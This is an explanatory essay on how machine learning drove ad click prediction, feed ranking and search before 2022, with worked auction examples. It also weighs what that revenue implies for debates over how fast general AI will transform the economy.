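# Machine learning in advertising, search and recommendation before 2022, and what its revenue says about the path to general AI

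## The systems in question and the dispute they bear on

Machine learning software sets its own parameters from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone has written out in full. By 2021 the largest internet companies used machine learning in their main products to choose advertisements, order the posts in people's feeds and rank search results. Those products earned hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

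Forecasters disagree about what that revenue implies for general AI, meaning a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Some take it as evidence that AI changes the economy gradually, so that weaker AI would already have transformed the world by the time general AI arrived. Others think that revenue from predicting clicks is almost no evidence of how, or how suddenly, general AI will arrive.

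### Advertisements, feeds and search results

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Google engineers, describes the model behind the company's search advertisements. In one example, a person types "yarn for sale" into Google and two shops want to advertise. The model estimates each advertisement's click-through rate, which is the share of its showings that end in a click. The estimates might be 15.3% for one shop and 10.4% for the other. They go into an auction along with the advertisers' bids. Quite often the best outcome is to show no advertisement, so the model has to get the size of each estimate right as well as the order of the two shops.

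The model had billions of weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and it learned from more than a hundred billion past examples. It processed them in chronological order and kept learning as new clicks came in, because what people click on changes over time.

Google's model used deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Deep learning spread through industry from about 2012, but click prediction is older. *Exploring Online Ad Images Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Approach* (2015) lists work on it from 2006 onwards, including a 2007 model that predicted clicks on new advertisements by logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Logistic regression became the industry's benchmark because it needed little computation and was easy to deploy, according to *CTR Prediction on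 Alibaba's Taobao Advertising Dataset* (2025). What "AI" added to advertising therefore depends on whether the term means deep learning, compared with logistic regression, or any machine learning, compared with hand-written rules.

Feeds work in a similar way, with posts in place of advertisements. Software that chooses and orders items for each user is called a recommender system. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains Facebook's version using an imaginary user, Juan. One friend has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, and another has posted a video from a morning run. Juan often comments on the runner's posts and tends to engage with videos more than photos, so Facebook ranks the video above the photo.

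The system makes that decision in several passes. It first gathers everything Juan could see, typically more than a thousand posts. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500, and larger neural networks then make separate predictions about each remaining post, such as whether Juan will like it or comment on it. The system combines the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it. A last pass mixes the types of content so that Juan does not get one video after another. Lada and colleagues write that the score is meant to reflect long-term value for the user, which Facebook gauges partly through surveys. Since this is a company describing its own motives to the public, the account is better evidence of how the system works than of its purpose.

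*The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019) reports that recommendation models used about 79% of the computing cycles that a Facebook production data centre spent on running trained AI models. *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018) describes some of the company's other models, which interpreted images and text to catch objectionable posts and to supply the recommender with information.

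Google added machine learning to a search engine that already worked. Early Google looked for pages that contained the words in the query, and engineers later wrote code for patterns such as common misspellings. Google's *How AI powers great search results* dates the first deep learning system in Search, RankBrain, to 2015. Google added another system in 2018 and, in 2019, BERT, a language model that takes account of how the words in a query combine. The company's example is the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Before BERT, the results were mostly about how to fill a prescription, because the software gave too little weight to the word "for". With BERT, they were about collecting medicine for someone else. Hundreds of older algorithms kept running alongside the new models, so it is hard to say how much of a good search result is due to machine learning.

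All of these systems are narrow AI, meaning each was built for one kind of task. They assign numbers to things that already exist, such as advertisements, posts or web pages, and the product sorts by those numbers. Generative AI produces new text, images or code, and it became a large business only after 2022. A click model could not have written the yarn shop's advertisement. A general language model was not an obvious substitute for a click model either, because click estimates need more precision than one should expect from general models of language, as Anil and colleagues remark. Google already had both kinds of system by early 2022. Its MUM model could generate language as well as interpret it, and Google used it for a few specialised jobs, such as searches about COVID-19 vaccines, but not to rank results.

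### Takeoff, and a test for it

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest economic effects to AI that transforms the world. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they take. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of the later argument has instead been about what the world looks like just before transformative AI exists.

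Gradualists expect weaker AI systems to have very large economic effects before transformative ones exist. They reason that whoever can build a world-changing system could have built a somewhat worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would still have been worth a great deal. Defenders of the discontinuity view think decisive capability can arrive without earlier systems of comparable economic effect. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his long debate with Paul Christiano, describes his comparison with the atomic bomb, which was not preceded by a slightly worse version that did slightly less damage. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep useful AI off the market for years, so even smooth technical progress might have little visible economic effect.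 A gradual takeoff would give governments and researchers some warning and weaker systems to experiment on, while a sudden one would force them to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

The other party to that debate is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. His February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" stated the gradualist view in a testable form. Christiano predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. Takeoff is "slow" in Christiano's sense if the four-year doubling comes first, though four years would count as moderate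 on Bostrom's scale.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same rule to estimates of past world output. It found only two apparent cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. Both fall before 3000 BC, where the estimates are very sparse. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

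*A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1, and AI output is now *a* and multiplies by *g* each year, total output doubles over the coming year once 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples every year, then *a* = 1, so the one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as all human workers together. Total output is then 2, up from about 1.01 four years earlier, when AI output was 1/81. That is very nearly a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would complete it, so takeoff only just counts as slow under the test.

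If AI output grows tenfold a year, the answer is the opposite. In that case *a* = 1/8, so the one-year doubling starts when AI is still an eighth the size of the human economy, and total output has hardly grown before then. The answer changes at roughly threefold annual growth.

Nobody can settle Christiano's test until growth has already exploded, but it has a consequence that can be observed earlier. For AI to double world output over four years, systems that fall short of the decisive ones must at some point produce on the scale of the whole economy, and their output must grow to that scale from a smaller one. An observer in 2021 could therefore check whether AI's contribution was already large and growing. Gradualists should expect to see that eventually, while the discontinuity view allows it without requiring it. Finding it would favour the gradualists to the extent that it would have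 been less likely if they were wrong, and much of the dispute is over how much less likely.

In the tripling case, AI amounts to about 1% of human output just four years before the economy starts doubling every year. A small AI sector in 2021 would therefore have been compatible with a gradual takeoff soon afterwards.

AI takeoff can also be measured by what systems could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them, instead of by world output. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Its author gave about even odds that this would take less than three years, and about 80% that it would take less than ten, if general AI arrives by 2100. Click prediction probably counts for very little on this measure, however much it earned, because few people ever had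 the job of predicting who would click on what. Editors and media buyers did a coarse version of that work by hand, for whole audiences at a time.

### Two questions and four measures of size

People often conflate the question of whether machine learning was economically huge before 2022 with the question of what that would imply about the arrival of general AI. Company accounts and experiments could in principle settle the first question, but settling the second takes more than accounts.

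A person can consistently accept that click models earned more than many whole industries and deny that this revenue is evidence about the path to general AI. They might think that general AI depends on some method that click models do not contain. They would then see advertising revenue, like revenue from databases or spreadsheets, as proof that useful software makes money. On their view, the revenue in 2021 would have been the same whether general AI later took a decade or a weekend to transform the economy, so it is not evidence for either outcome. To persuade them, a gradualist would need a further premise, for instance that click models and general AI belong to one line of technology, or that markets reliably pay for partial progress towards any valuable capability.

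Conversely, someone could think that machine learning had added rather little by 2021 and still be a gradualist, because they think the four-year doubling was still to come.

"Huge" is also ambiguous, because people use it to describe at least four quantities. The easiest to find is the total revenue of the firm that uses machine learning. For a hypothetical search company that sells $100 million of advertising a year, this is the full $100 million, which includes whatever the company earns because of people's habit of searching there, its good sales force, and its working ordinary software.

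Incremental revenue is the revenue the company would lose if it replaced the learned system with a stated simpler alternative. Suppose revenue falls from $100 million to $95 million when engineers replace the neural network with logistic regression, and to $60 million when they drop prediction and show the ad with the highest bid. The incremental revenue is $5 million measured against the first alternative and $40 million against the second. Both figures are correct, so an incremental revenue figure means very little unless the alternative is stated.

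Value to users is also distinct from revenue. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the value that people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The person who wanted to collect someone else's medicine paid Google nothing for the better answer, so the benefit could be considerable without appearing in the company's sales. Revenue can also grow without a matching gain to users, if a feed holds people's attention for longer than they would have chosen and shows them more advertisements.

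Contribution to GDP is the quantity closest to Christiano's test. GDP counts the value of final goods and services, and advertising is mostly something businesses buy to sell their own products. The price of the yarn already includes the yarn shop's advertising bill. If the shop moves its budget from the local newspaper to the search engine, the search company's revenue rises, but total output may not change. Output rises if better-aimed advertisements lead to more production, or let the shop find the same customers with less effort. Christiano framed the test in terms of world output, so applying it to a technology company's revenue requires estimating how much of that revenue machine learning earned, and then how much of that part reflects goods and services that would not otherwise have existed.

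## How predicting clicks and views produces revenue

A search engine that charges by the click earns nothing from advertisements that people ignore. It has to choose which advertisements to show before anyone has clicked, so it predicts how likely people are to click on each one, and the prediction also helps to set the price. Feeds and video sites earn money from prediction less directly, by using it to keep people there longer so that they see more advertisements.

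*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) describes how the market for online advertising changed. From 1994, websites mostly sold banners by the thousand showings, under contracts negotiated one at a time. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture, let advertisers bid on keywords and pay only for clicks. The highest bidder got the top position and paid its own bid, which made the auction unstable. Suppose three advertisers compete for two positions, and a click is worth $10 to the first, $4 to the second and $2 to the third. The second bids $2.01 to be sure of a position, the first bids $2.02 to get above it, the second answers with $2.03, and so on. This gave advertisers a reason to build robots that only adjusted bids.

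Google's February 2002 auction design charged each advertiser only what it needed to hold its position, so advertisers had much less to gain from constantly adjusting their bids. In 2005, these auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue. Yahoo, which had bought Overture, also adopted the new pricing rule, but in mid-2006 it still ranked advertisements by bid alone. Google ranked them by bid multiplied by a quality score, which at first was the estimated click-through rate.

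### From a search to a price

In *How auctions set ad prices* (2008), Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, outlined the procedure for the public. Google collects the ads whose keywords match the query, orders them by bid and quality score, and puts the highest-ranked ad in the most prominent place. If the user clicks on an ad, the advertiser pays the minimum needed to keep its position.

Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, gives the rule as a formula. Call an advertiser's bid per click *b* and its predicted click-through rate *e*. The auction ranks advertisers by *b* × *e*, which is the amount the search engine could expect from one showing if the advertiser paid its full bid. The advertiser in first place pays

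*p*₁ = *b*₂*e*₂ / *e*₁

per click, where the subscript 2 marks the runner-up. At any lower price its own score would fall below the runner-up's.

Two advertisers, A and B, compete for one position. A bids $2.00 per click, and people click on its ad 1% of the time. B bids $0.50 per click, and people click on its ad 5% of the time. If the platform ranks by bid alone, A wins and pays B's bid of $0.50 for each click. Showing A's ad a thousand times produces 10 clicks and earns the platform $5.

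If the platform ranks by bid times click rate, A scores 2 cents and B scores 2.5 cents. B wins and pays $2.00 × 1% ÷ 5%, or $0.40 a click. A thousand showings now produce 50 clicks and earn $20. The price per click has fallen, but revenue is four times as high because people click five times as often. B gets its clicks for less than it bid, and more users see something they want to click on.

If both advertisements had run for a year, a table of past clicks would have given the same two rates, so the extra $15 should not be credited to machine learning. Google's scores originally came from historical click-through rates, and Varian writes that Google later refined them with statistical models.

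Counting past clicks is a poor way to estimate the click rate of an advertisement with little history. An advertisement with a true rate of 1% will, by chance, get 15 or more clicks in its first thousand showings about one time in twelve, and counting would put its rate at 1.5% or higher. A new advertisement has no record to count. A learned model can use evidence from other advertisements that share its words, its advertiser or its kind of query. The value of a learned model therefore depends partly on how much of the business comes from rare queries and new advertisements.

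### Why the size of the estimate matters

A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies, so that people click about 5% of the time when it predicts 5%. A model can put every pair of advertisements in the right order and still be badly calibrated. That might not matter much for a list of search results, but an auction uses the predicted probabilities to calculate scores and prices.

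Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 1.5% for A when it is actually 1%. The model still correctly predicts that people are more likely to click on B, but A's score rises to 3 cents, above B's 2.5 cents, so A wins. A pays $0.50 × 5% ÷ 1.5%, or about $1.67 a click, and its 10 actual clicks earn the platform about $16.70. That is a sixth less revenue than with the correct rate, and 40 fewer people click. A also pays more than three times as much per click as it would have if the platform had ranked by bid alone.

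An error can also cost the platform money when the right advertisement wins. If the model estimates A's click rate correctly but puts B's at 10%, B keeps first place and its price per click falls to $0.20, so the platform earns $10 from the same 50 clicks.

| Ranking rule and prediction | Winner | Price per click | Actual clicks per 1,000 showings | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid alone | A | $0.50 | 10 | $5.00 |
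| Bid × rate, both rates correct | B | $0.40 | 50 | $20.00 |
| Bid × rate, A put at 1.5% | A | $1.67 | 10 | $16.67 |
| Bid × rate, B put at 10% | B | $0.20 | 50 | $10.00 |
| Bid × rate, B put at 4.5% | B | $0.44 | 50 | $22.22 |

In the last row, the model underrates B slightly and the platform earns more than it would with perfect predictions, because B has to pay extra to make up for its lower score. Advertisers would probably reduce their bids if this happened regularly, but short-run revenue is still an imperfect measure of how good a click model is.

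If the model doubled every estimate, the order and the prices would stay the same, because the error cancels out of the formula. But the error could still affect whether the platform shows any advertisement at all. Suppose the platform leaves the space empty unless an advertisement scores at least 3 cents, to avoid annoying people. Neither A nor B qualifies at the correct rates. With doubled estimates they score 4 and 5 cents, so the platform shows an advertisement when it should have left the space empty.

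The runner-up's click estimate sets the winner's price, but the runner-up may rarely appear in first place, so there are few clicks from which to learn how it would do there. Anil and colleagues describe this problem in Google's system. Irrelevant advertisements pose a similar problem. The model has to give them low estimates to keep them off the page, but because they are rarely shown, it has few examples of people ignoring them.

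### Learning from logged clicks

Users produce the labels for the training data, so companies do not have to pay anyone to label it. Each time the platform shows an advertisement, it records a 1 if the user clicks and a 0 otherwise. Engineers then train the model to fit its predicted probabilities to these records.

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, set out the method that Google used for search advertising at the time, which was logistic regression. If *total* is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*total*)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant. The penalty for a prediction *p* is the log loss:

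loss = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

Here *y* is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, so only one of the two terms is nonzero for any showing. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. If the model predicted 5% and the user clicked, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0. If the user did not click, it is −log 0.95, or about 0.05.

Log loss suits an auction because the prediction that minimises it is the true click rate. If people click a fraction *q* of the time, the average loss from predicting *p* is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so predicting too high or too low increases the average loss.

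A costly error may raise the average loss only slightly. For advertisement A, the average loss is about 0.0560 at the correct prediction of 1% and 0.0570 at the wrong prediction of 1.5%. That increase is less than 2%, but in the example above the error cost the platform a sixth of its revenue. Most errors do not change which advertisement wins and would cost far less. Still, costly errors like this one help explain why engineers at these companies care about improvements that look negligible on paper.

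After each example, the training procedure adjusts the weights of the features that were present, in proportion to the difference between the prediction and the label. If the model predicted 5% and the user clicked, those weights go up. The other weights don't change, which makes it practical to train a very large model.

The data are sparse, meaning that almost every feature is absent from almost every example. A feature might be the presence of the word "yarn" in the query or a particular phrase in the advertisement. Google's model had billions of possible features, but a typical example contained only hundreds. In some of the models, half of the distinct features occurred just once among billions of training examples. A system can't learn much from a feature that appears only once, so much of the engineering McMahan and colleagues describe is for deciding which features to keep in memory.

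Clicks are also rarer than non-clicks, and each one carries more information. Google kept every query with a click and only a fraction of those without one. It gave more weight to the no-click queries it kept, counting each ten times if it kept one in ten, so that the model wouldn't overestimate how often people click.

When predictions were still too high or too low for a whole group of cases, Google corrected them with a curve fitted to observed clicks. The guarantees of such a correction are limited because the model influences its own future data. It helps determine which advertisements are shown, and the platform gets data only on those. McMahan and colleagues note that the system must sometimes show advertisements for which it has little data, and accept that some will do badly.

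### From logistic regression to neural networks

Some of the largest gains in the 2013 paper came from training the same simple model better. Ordinary training uses one step size for all the model's weights and shrinks it over time. McMahan and colleagues compare this to estimating the bias of ten coins when one is tossed far more often than the others. A thousand tosses of that coin are no reason to make smaller adjustments to the estimates for the rest.

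Giving every weight its own step size cut the model's ranking error by 11.2%. This error, equal to one minus the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen unclicked example above a randomly chosen clicked one. Google's engineers considered a 1% reduction large. Another method saved memory by setting most weights to exactly zero. A cruder rule, which ignored each feature until it had appeared often enough, needed more than three times as many non-zero weights to reach the same accuracy.

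They also tried dropout, which randomly deletes parts of the input during training and had recently helped image-recognition networks. It gave no benefit and usually made the predictions worse. They reasoned that clicks are noisy and the features are already sparse, so deleting some features just throws away data.

Logistic regression is limited because it only adds up the separate effects of its signals. If people click on umbrella advertisements mainly when it is raining, one weight for umbrellas and another for rain cannot express this, so an engineer has to think of the combination and add it as a feature. With thousands of signals, nobody will think of all the useful combinations.

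Facebook used decision trees to find combinations of features. A decision tree sorts examples into leaves through a series of tests, and one leaf could be "umbrella advertisement, raining". Facebook built its trees by boosting, which trains many small trees in sequence, each to reduce the errors left by those before it. It then used the trees' output as features in a logistic regression. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that the combined model beat either method alone by over 3%, which it describes as a significant improvement for the overall system. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers at the time.

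Boosted trees were also important in search. Zhou, Li and Zhao (2017) describe one version as among the most important models for ranking results at Bing, Yahoo and Yandex. Much of the machine learning in commercial products in the early 2010s was therefore not deep learning.

Neural networks handle sparse data with embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that each stand for one category, such as a word, a user or a video. Logistic regression learns a single weight for "yarn", while a network might learn sixteen numbers for it. Training tends to give similar numbers to categories that people treat in similar ways, so what the model learns about "yarn" can also apply to "wool".

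The idea comes from older recommender systems, which gave each user and each item a list of numbers. To predict a user's rating of an item, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added the results. If a user's list is (2, 0.5), a knitting video with the list (1.5, 0) gets a predicted rating of 3, and a football video with the list (0, 2) gets 1. Nobody has to decide in advance that the first number represents an interest in crafts.

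*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system that used one deep network to find candidate videos and another to rank them. Covington and Adams call the performance improvements from deep learning dramatic, but they were writing about their own product, so their description is probably weaker evidence than a measured comparison would be.

*Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes DLRM, a Facebook model. DLRM looks up an embedding for each category, and a small network converts the numerical data into a list of the same length as each embedding. The model then multiplies every pair of lists, as in the knitting example, and a second network turns the results into a probability. It combines only pairs because its designers doubted that more complicated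 combinations would be worth the extra computation.

DLRM was slightly more accurate than Deep & Cross, a rival network, on a public set of about 45 million advertising records from the company Criteo, collected over seven days. Neither model was tuned much, and both had about 540 million parameters. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the two networks inside DLRM account for well under a million of these. Nearly all the rest are entries in the embedding tables, which are learned lookup tables, so the model does fairly little computation for its size.

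The paper reports accuracy and speed but no effect on revenue. The gains in the other papers are hard to combine because each team used its own data and compared its model with a different alternative. Google's 11.2% was a reduction in ranking error compared with the same model using a single step size for all weights. Facebook's 3% was a gain over trees alone and over regression alone. Neither figure is a percentage of revenue, and the umbrella and yarn examples suggest that a better model is worth more on some queries than on others.

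### A mature advertising model

By 2022 Google's search advertising model had embeddings and several neural layers. Anil and colleagues describe a product that was already hard to improve. They measured accuracy by AUC within each query, because this measure tracked the company's business metrics well, and counted any gain above 0.1% as significant. Many dozens of engineers might be working on one such model.

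Making the network bigger was a poor way to get such gains. Doubling its hidden layers improved accuracy by 0.13% but required 36% more computation for training. A more sophisticated training algorithm improved accuracy by 0.44% with about 10% more computation. Distillation, in which each new model learns from a larger model's predictions as well as from the clicks, improved it by more than 0.4% with almost no extra computation per model.

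The largest gain, 0.81%, came from adding a second penalty for ranking an unclicked advertisement above a clicked one in the same query. This improved the ranking but disturbed the calibration, because a model can rank well even when all its probabilities are wrong. The engineers had to add a further correction to keep the predictions usable as probabilities.

People click more on whatever is at the top of the page, so a high click rate may reflect a good advertisement or just a good position. To separate these effects, Google split its model into a large part that estimated the advertisement's quality once and a much smaller part that estimated the effect of each possible placement and format, sometimes hundreds of times for one advertisement. The split also saved computation, which mattered because the system handled billions of queries a day.

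With deep networks, predictions became hard to reproduce. When the engineers trained the same network twice on the same data, the two versions' individual predictions could differ by as much as 20%, even though their average accuracy was the same. In the earlier auction, an estimate for A that is 20% too high raises B's price from $0.40 to $0.48, although nothing about either advertiser has changed. This variation also makes research harder, since an apparent improvement may vanish when someone retrains the model. Replacing one of the network's basic functions with a smoother one reduced the difference to less than 10% and improved accuracy slightly.

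The model processed text with an older method, using short word fragments and simple dense layers. The engineers knew that attention layers, the main component of modern language models, might represent language better, but they found that the simpler method gave a better balance of accuracy and cost, partly because queries and advertisement headlines are so short.

Click models of this type were still in use after generative AI became a business. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (2025) describes Google's infrastructure for training them.

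### Feeds, videos and time spent

A video site has to choose from more candidates than a search auction does. In search, keywords narrow down the advertisements before any computationally heavy model runs, but someone who opens YouTube may not have typed anything, and the site has millions of videos. If a good ranking model took a tenth of a millisecond per video, it would need more than eight minutes for five million videos and 0.03 seconds for three hundred.

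YouTube therefore split the work into two stages, much like the passes in Facebook's feed. In the lecture slides *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, del Río (2016) explains that the first stage, candidate generation, reduced millions of videos to hundreds for the second stage to rank. YouTube treated candidate generation as a classification problem with millions of possible answers, in which the right answer was the video the user went on to watch. If the first stage dropped a video by mistake, the second stage could not recover it, because it ranked only the videos that remained.

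A feed that combines several predictions into one score, as Facebook's does, also needs a weight for each prediction. In an advertising auction, the bid gives the dollar value of a click. Nobody bids for a place among the unpaid posts, so the company has to decide how much a comment is worth compared with a like.

People choose how much each predicted action counts, and that choice can matter as much as the predictions. For example, one post might have a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while another has an 8% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If a comment counts as much as five likes, the posts score 0.25 and 0.33, and the second ranks higher. If a comment counts as much as two likes, they score 0.22 and 0.18, and the first ranks higher. The order changes even though the model and its accuracy stay the same.

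Clicks can also be a misleading target for videos, since a lurid title attracts people who leave after a few seconds. Suppose one video gets a click 10% of the time and those who click watch for 30 seconds, while another gets a click 4% of the time and they watch for five minutes. A system that ranks by clicks would rank the first video higher, even though the second has an expected viewing time of 12 seconds per showing, compared with 3 for the first.

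More viewing time usually means more places for advertisements. Suppose the average user watches for an hour a day, sees an advertisement every six minutes and brings in one cent per advertisement, or 10 cents a day. A better recommender that adds three minutes of viewing a day brings in another half a cent, provided that advertisers pay the same price for the extra places. A better advertising model raises the revenue per advertisement instead, and a 5% increase would also add half a cent a day.

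Each improvement makes the other slightly more valuable, because the company also earns the higher price on the extra minutes. The company reports the gains from both as advertising revenue. Because no transaction puts a price on a well-chosen video, as the auction does on a click, a company can find out what its recommender earns only by changing it for some users and comparing them with the rest.

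## The claim that machine learning was already a huge business

In April 2022 Alex Altair asked on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks, why deep learning had not generated significant economic value. Altair had been impressed by research results since 2016, the year of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and thought the newer systems seemed so general that someone should be making enormous amounts of money from them. But Altair could not find good versions of several products that seemed within reach, such as software that summarises books or laws on demand, tools that help writers brainstorm, and radically better web search. Generative AI has since provided some of these products.

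Most of the explanations Altair suggested were reasons why the money might not have arrived yet. The research results might not suit real products, the models might cost too much to run, or turning a discovery into something popular might take a long time. But Altair also considered that the models might already be part of the economy without people knowing it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, took this last view and denied the premise of the question. Gwern told Altair to look at a smartphone, where deep learning recognised the owner's face, did most of the camera's work, transcribed speech and translated web pages. It also powered recommendations on YouTube and in the app store, search results, and the advertisements shown with them. Gwern also listed traffic forecasts and the cooling of data centres.

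Of the uses on Gwern's list, only recommendations, search results and advertisements are tied to large, published revenues, so the claim that deep learning was already a huge business depends mostly on them. Better face recognition may sell a few more phones, and hardly anyone pays to have a web page translated.

### A marginal addition or the backbone

Another participant went through the list item by item and thought that Gwern's conclusion was probably right but that many of the examples exaggerated the role of deep learning. The participant accepted transcription, translation and speech synthesis as fair examples, but argued that spam filters had worked well enough before deep learning and that the main tricks in phone cameras did not use it. For recommendations and advertisements, companies presumably used deep learning in a few specific places, where it added marginal value to a larger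 system and was "not the backbone".

The critic had also heard from Google developers that the company once pushed them to design apps around AI, then largely abandoned the idea. Most of the models did badly on data unlike their training data, so the apps needed ordinary software as a fallback. This account is second-hand, and the critic acknowledged guessing how the recommenders worked.

The guess was probably wrong about how the largest systems were engineered. By 2016, YouTube used deep networks both to find candidate videos and to rank them. Facebook ranked its feed with neural networks, and Google used one to predict clicks on search ads. Without these models or a replacement, the products would have had little basis for sorting what they showed.

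But a model can be central to a product and still add little revenue compared with the simpler model it replaced. If Google had gone back to logistic regression, it would have chosen somewhat worse advertisements but still charged for clicks on them. The critic could therefore be right that the added value was marginal, even if wrong about how central the models were.

One participant, who worked at a large technology company, said that large language models often improved on well-trained classical models, such as logistic regression, by only about 1–2% in recommendation, ranking and classification. The participant added that this was still worth a lot in revenue. The figure is hard to interpret because the participant did not specify what improved by 1–2%.

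### Improvements that users do not see

Some participants objected that the products they used did not feel much better. Recommendations, for example, seemed no better than those of Netflix or Amazon ten years earlier. Gwern replied that users are badly placed to judge. When Google Translate switched from a statistical method based on short word sequences to a neural network, the quality jumped so much that attentive users noticed before Google announced the change. Other users kept using the site without noticing. People who started later never saw the old version, and many earlier users forgot how bad it had been.

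Gwern also explained why Google's neural translation software took so long to appear. Google gives translations away, so each one has to cost the company almost nothing, and neural translation only became cheap enough once Google had its own AI chips. Until then, a much better translator existed in the laboratory but had almost no economic value. Because Google released it for free, someone who followed only the company's revenue might have missed both the delay and the improvement.

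Gwern argued that if deep learning were improving services everywhere behind the scenes, the world would look just as it did in 2022. That seems right, but it might also have looked that way if deep learning had added very little. Another participant pointed out that products might have been improving at a fairly constant rate unrelated to the famous research results. What users notice is therefore poor evidence for either side.

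Evidence from inside companies is better. Gwern noted that when companies do report the gains from better recommendations, the implied revenue is large. He also said that around 2014 Google could make a business case for spending $130 million on Nvidia's graphics chips, which are used to train neural networks. That suggests Google expected deep learning to be worth at least $130 million, but this is a small sum for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. Gwern also argued that technology shares had done extremely well, but this reflects investors' expectations rather than what companies had earned from the models.

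Altair and Gwern were also partly answering different questions. Altair asked where the new kinds of product were, while most of Gwern's examples were improvements to existing ones. Gwern agreed it was reasonable to ask why so few products were both new and obviously built on deep learning. Suggested reasons included a shortage of graphics chips, too few people who could apply the methods, and companies keeping their best models from the public for fear of bad publicity. Gwern and Altair could therefore both be right, since deep learning could earn a lot of money before it gave consumers much that was new.

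### The revenue and what the companies said about it

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $209.5 billion from advertising in 2021, or 81% of its total revenue, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2022). Facebook's parent company, Meta (2022), reported $114.9 billion, or 97% of its total. Amazon earned about $31 billion from advertising, bringing the total for the three companies to about $356 billion.

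| Source of advertising revenue | 2021, $ billion | Where the advertisements appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other Google properties | 149.0 | Mostly beside search results |
| YouTube | 28.8 | With videos |
| Google Network | 31.7 | On other companies' sites and apps |
| Meta | 114.9 | In feeds and other parts of its apps |
| Amazon | 31.2 | Mostly in Amazon's own store |
| Total | about 356 | |

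This figure is the total revenue of businesses that used machine learning, not the amount that machine learning added. It includes Google's Network revenue, most of which Google paid to the owners of the sites and apps where the advertisements appeared. It leaves out other companies with similar systems, such as Alibaba, and free improvements like better translation.

Many things besides machine learning affect this revenue. Alphabet's advertising revenue rose by 43% in 2021, but its models are very unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Alphabet pointed to an increase in searches and to the pandemic, which had depressed advertising in 2020 and so made the growth look larger. It also described a long-running shift of users and advertising from offline to online.

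Meta's advertising revenue rose by 37% in 2021. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than in 2020 and charged 24% more for each one, which together account for nearly all of the increase (1.10 × 1.24 ≈ 1.36). Prices could have risen because better predictions made each advertisement more valuable or because more businesses were bidding for the same places, and these figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

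The companies gave machine learning a good deal of credit, but mostly in general terms. Alphabet wrote that AI and machine learning were increasingly driving many of its latest innovations. Its examples were MUM, which it was still experimenting with in search, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither can have earned much of the $209.5 billion. In the part of its annual report on how it makes money, Alphabet described showing people relevant advertisements that they would click on, without mentioning AI or machine learning.

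In Alphabet's (2022) press release on its results, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that investment in AI was improving the company's most important products. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, attributed the quarter's revenue to strong spending by advertisers, a lot of online activity by consumers and growth in cloud computing. These statements are compatible, since better products may be one reason why people spend time online and advertisers spend money there, but Porat did not mention AI when she explained the revenue.

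That is weak evidence, because by 2022 click prediction was an old and routine part of Google's business, and companies tend to tell investors about what is new. According to Alphabet's annual report, 15% of the searches Google saw each day were new, which suggests that the models were still needed, since counts of past clicks alone could not cover those searches.

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results* (2022), prepared remarks to investors, Mark Zuckerberg named AI as one of seven investment priorities and said its returns had routinely been stronger than the company expected. He credited AI with better advertisements that needed less data, more relevant short videos, and better ranking of content in general. He did not quantify any of these effects.

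Zuckerberg also had a reason to emphasise AI. Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer, told the same investors that Apple's changes to its phone software had made Meta's advertising less accurate. AI would be part of the solution if it could choose good advertisements with less data.

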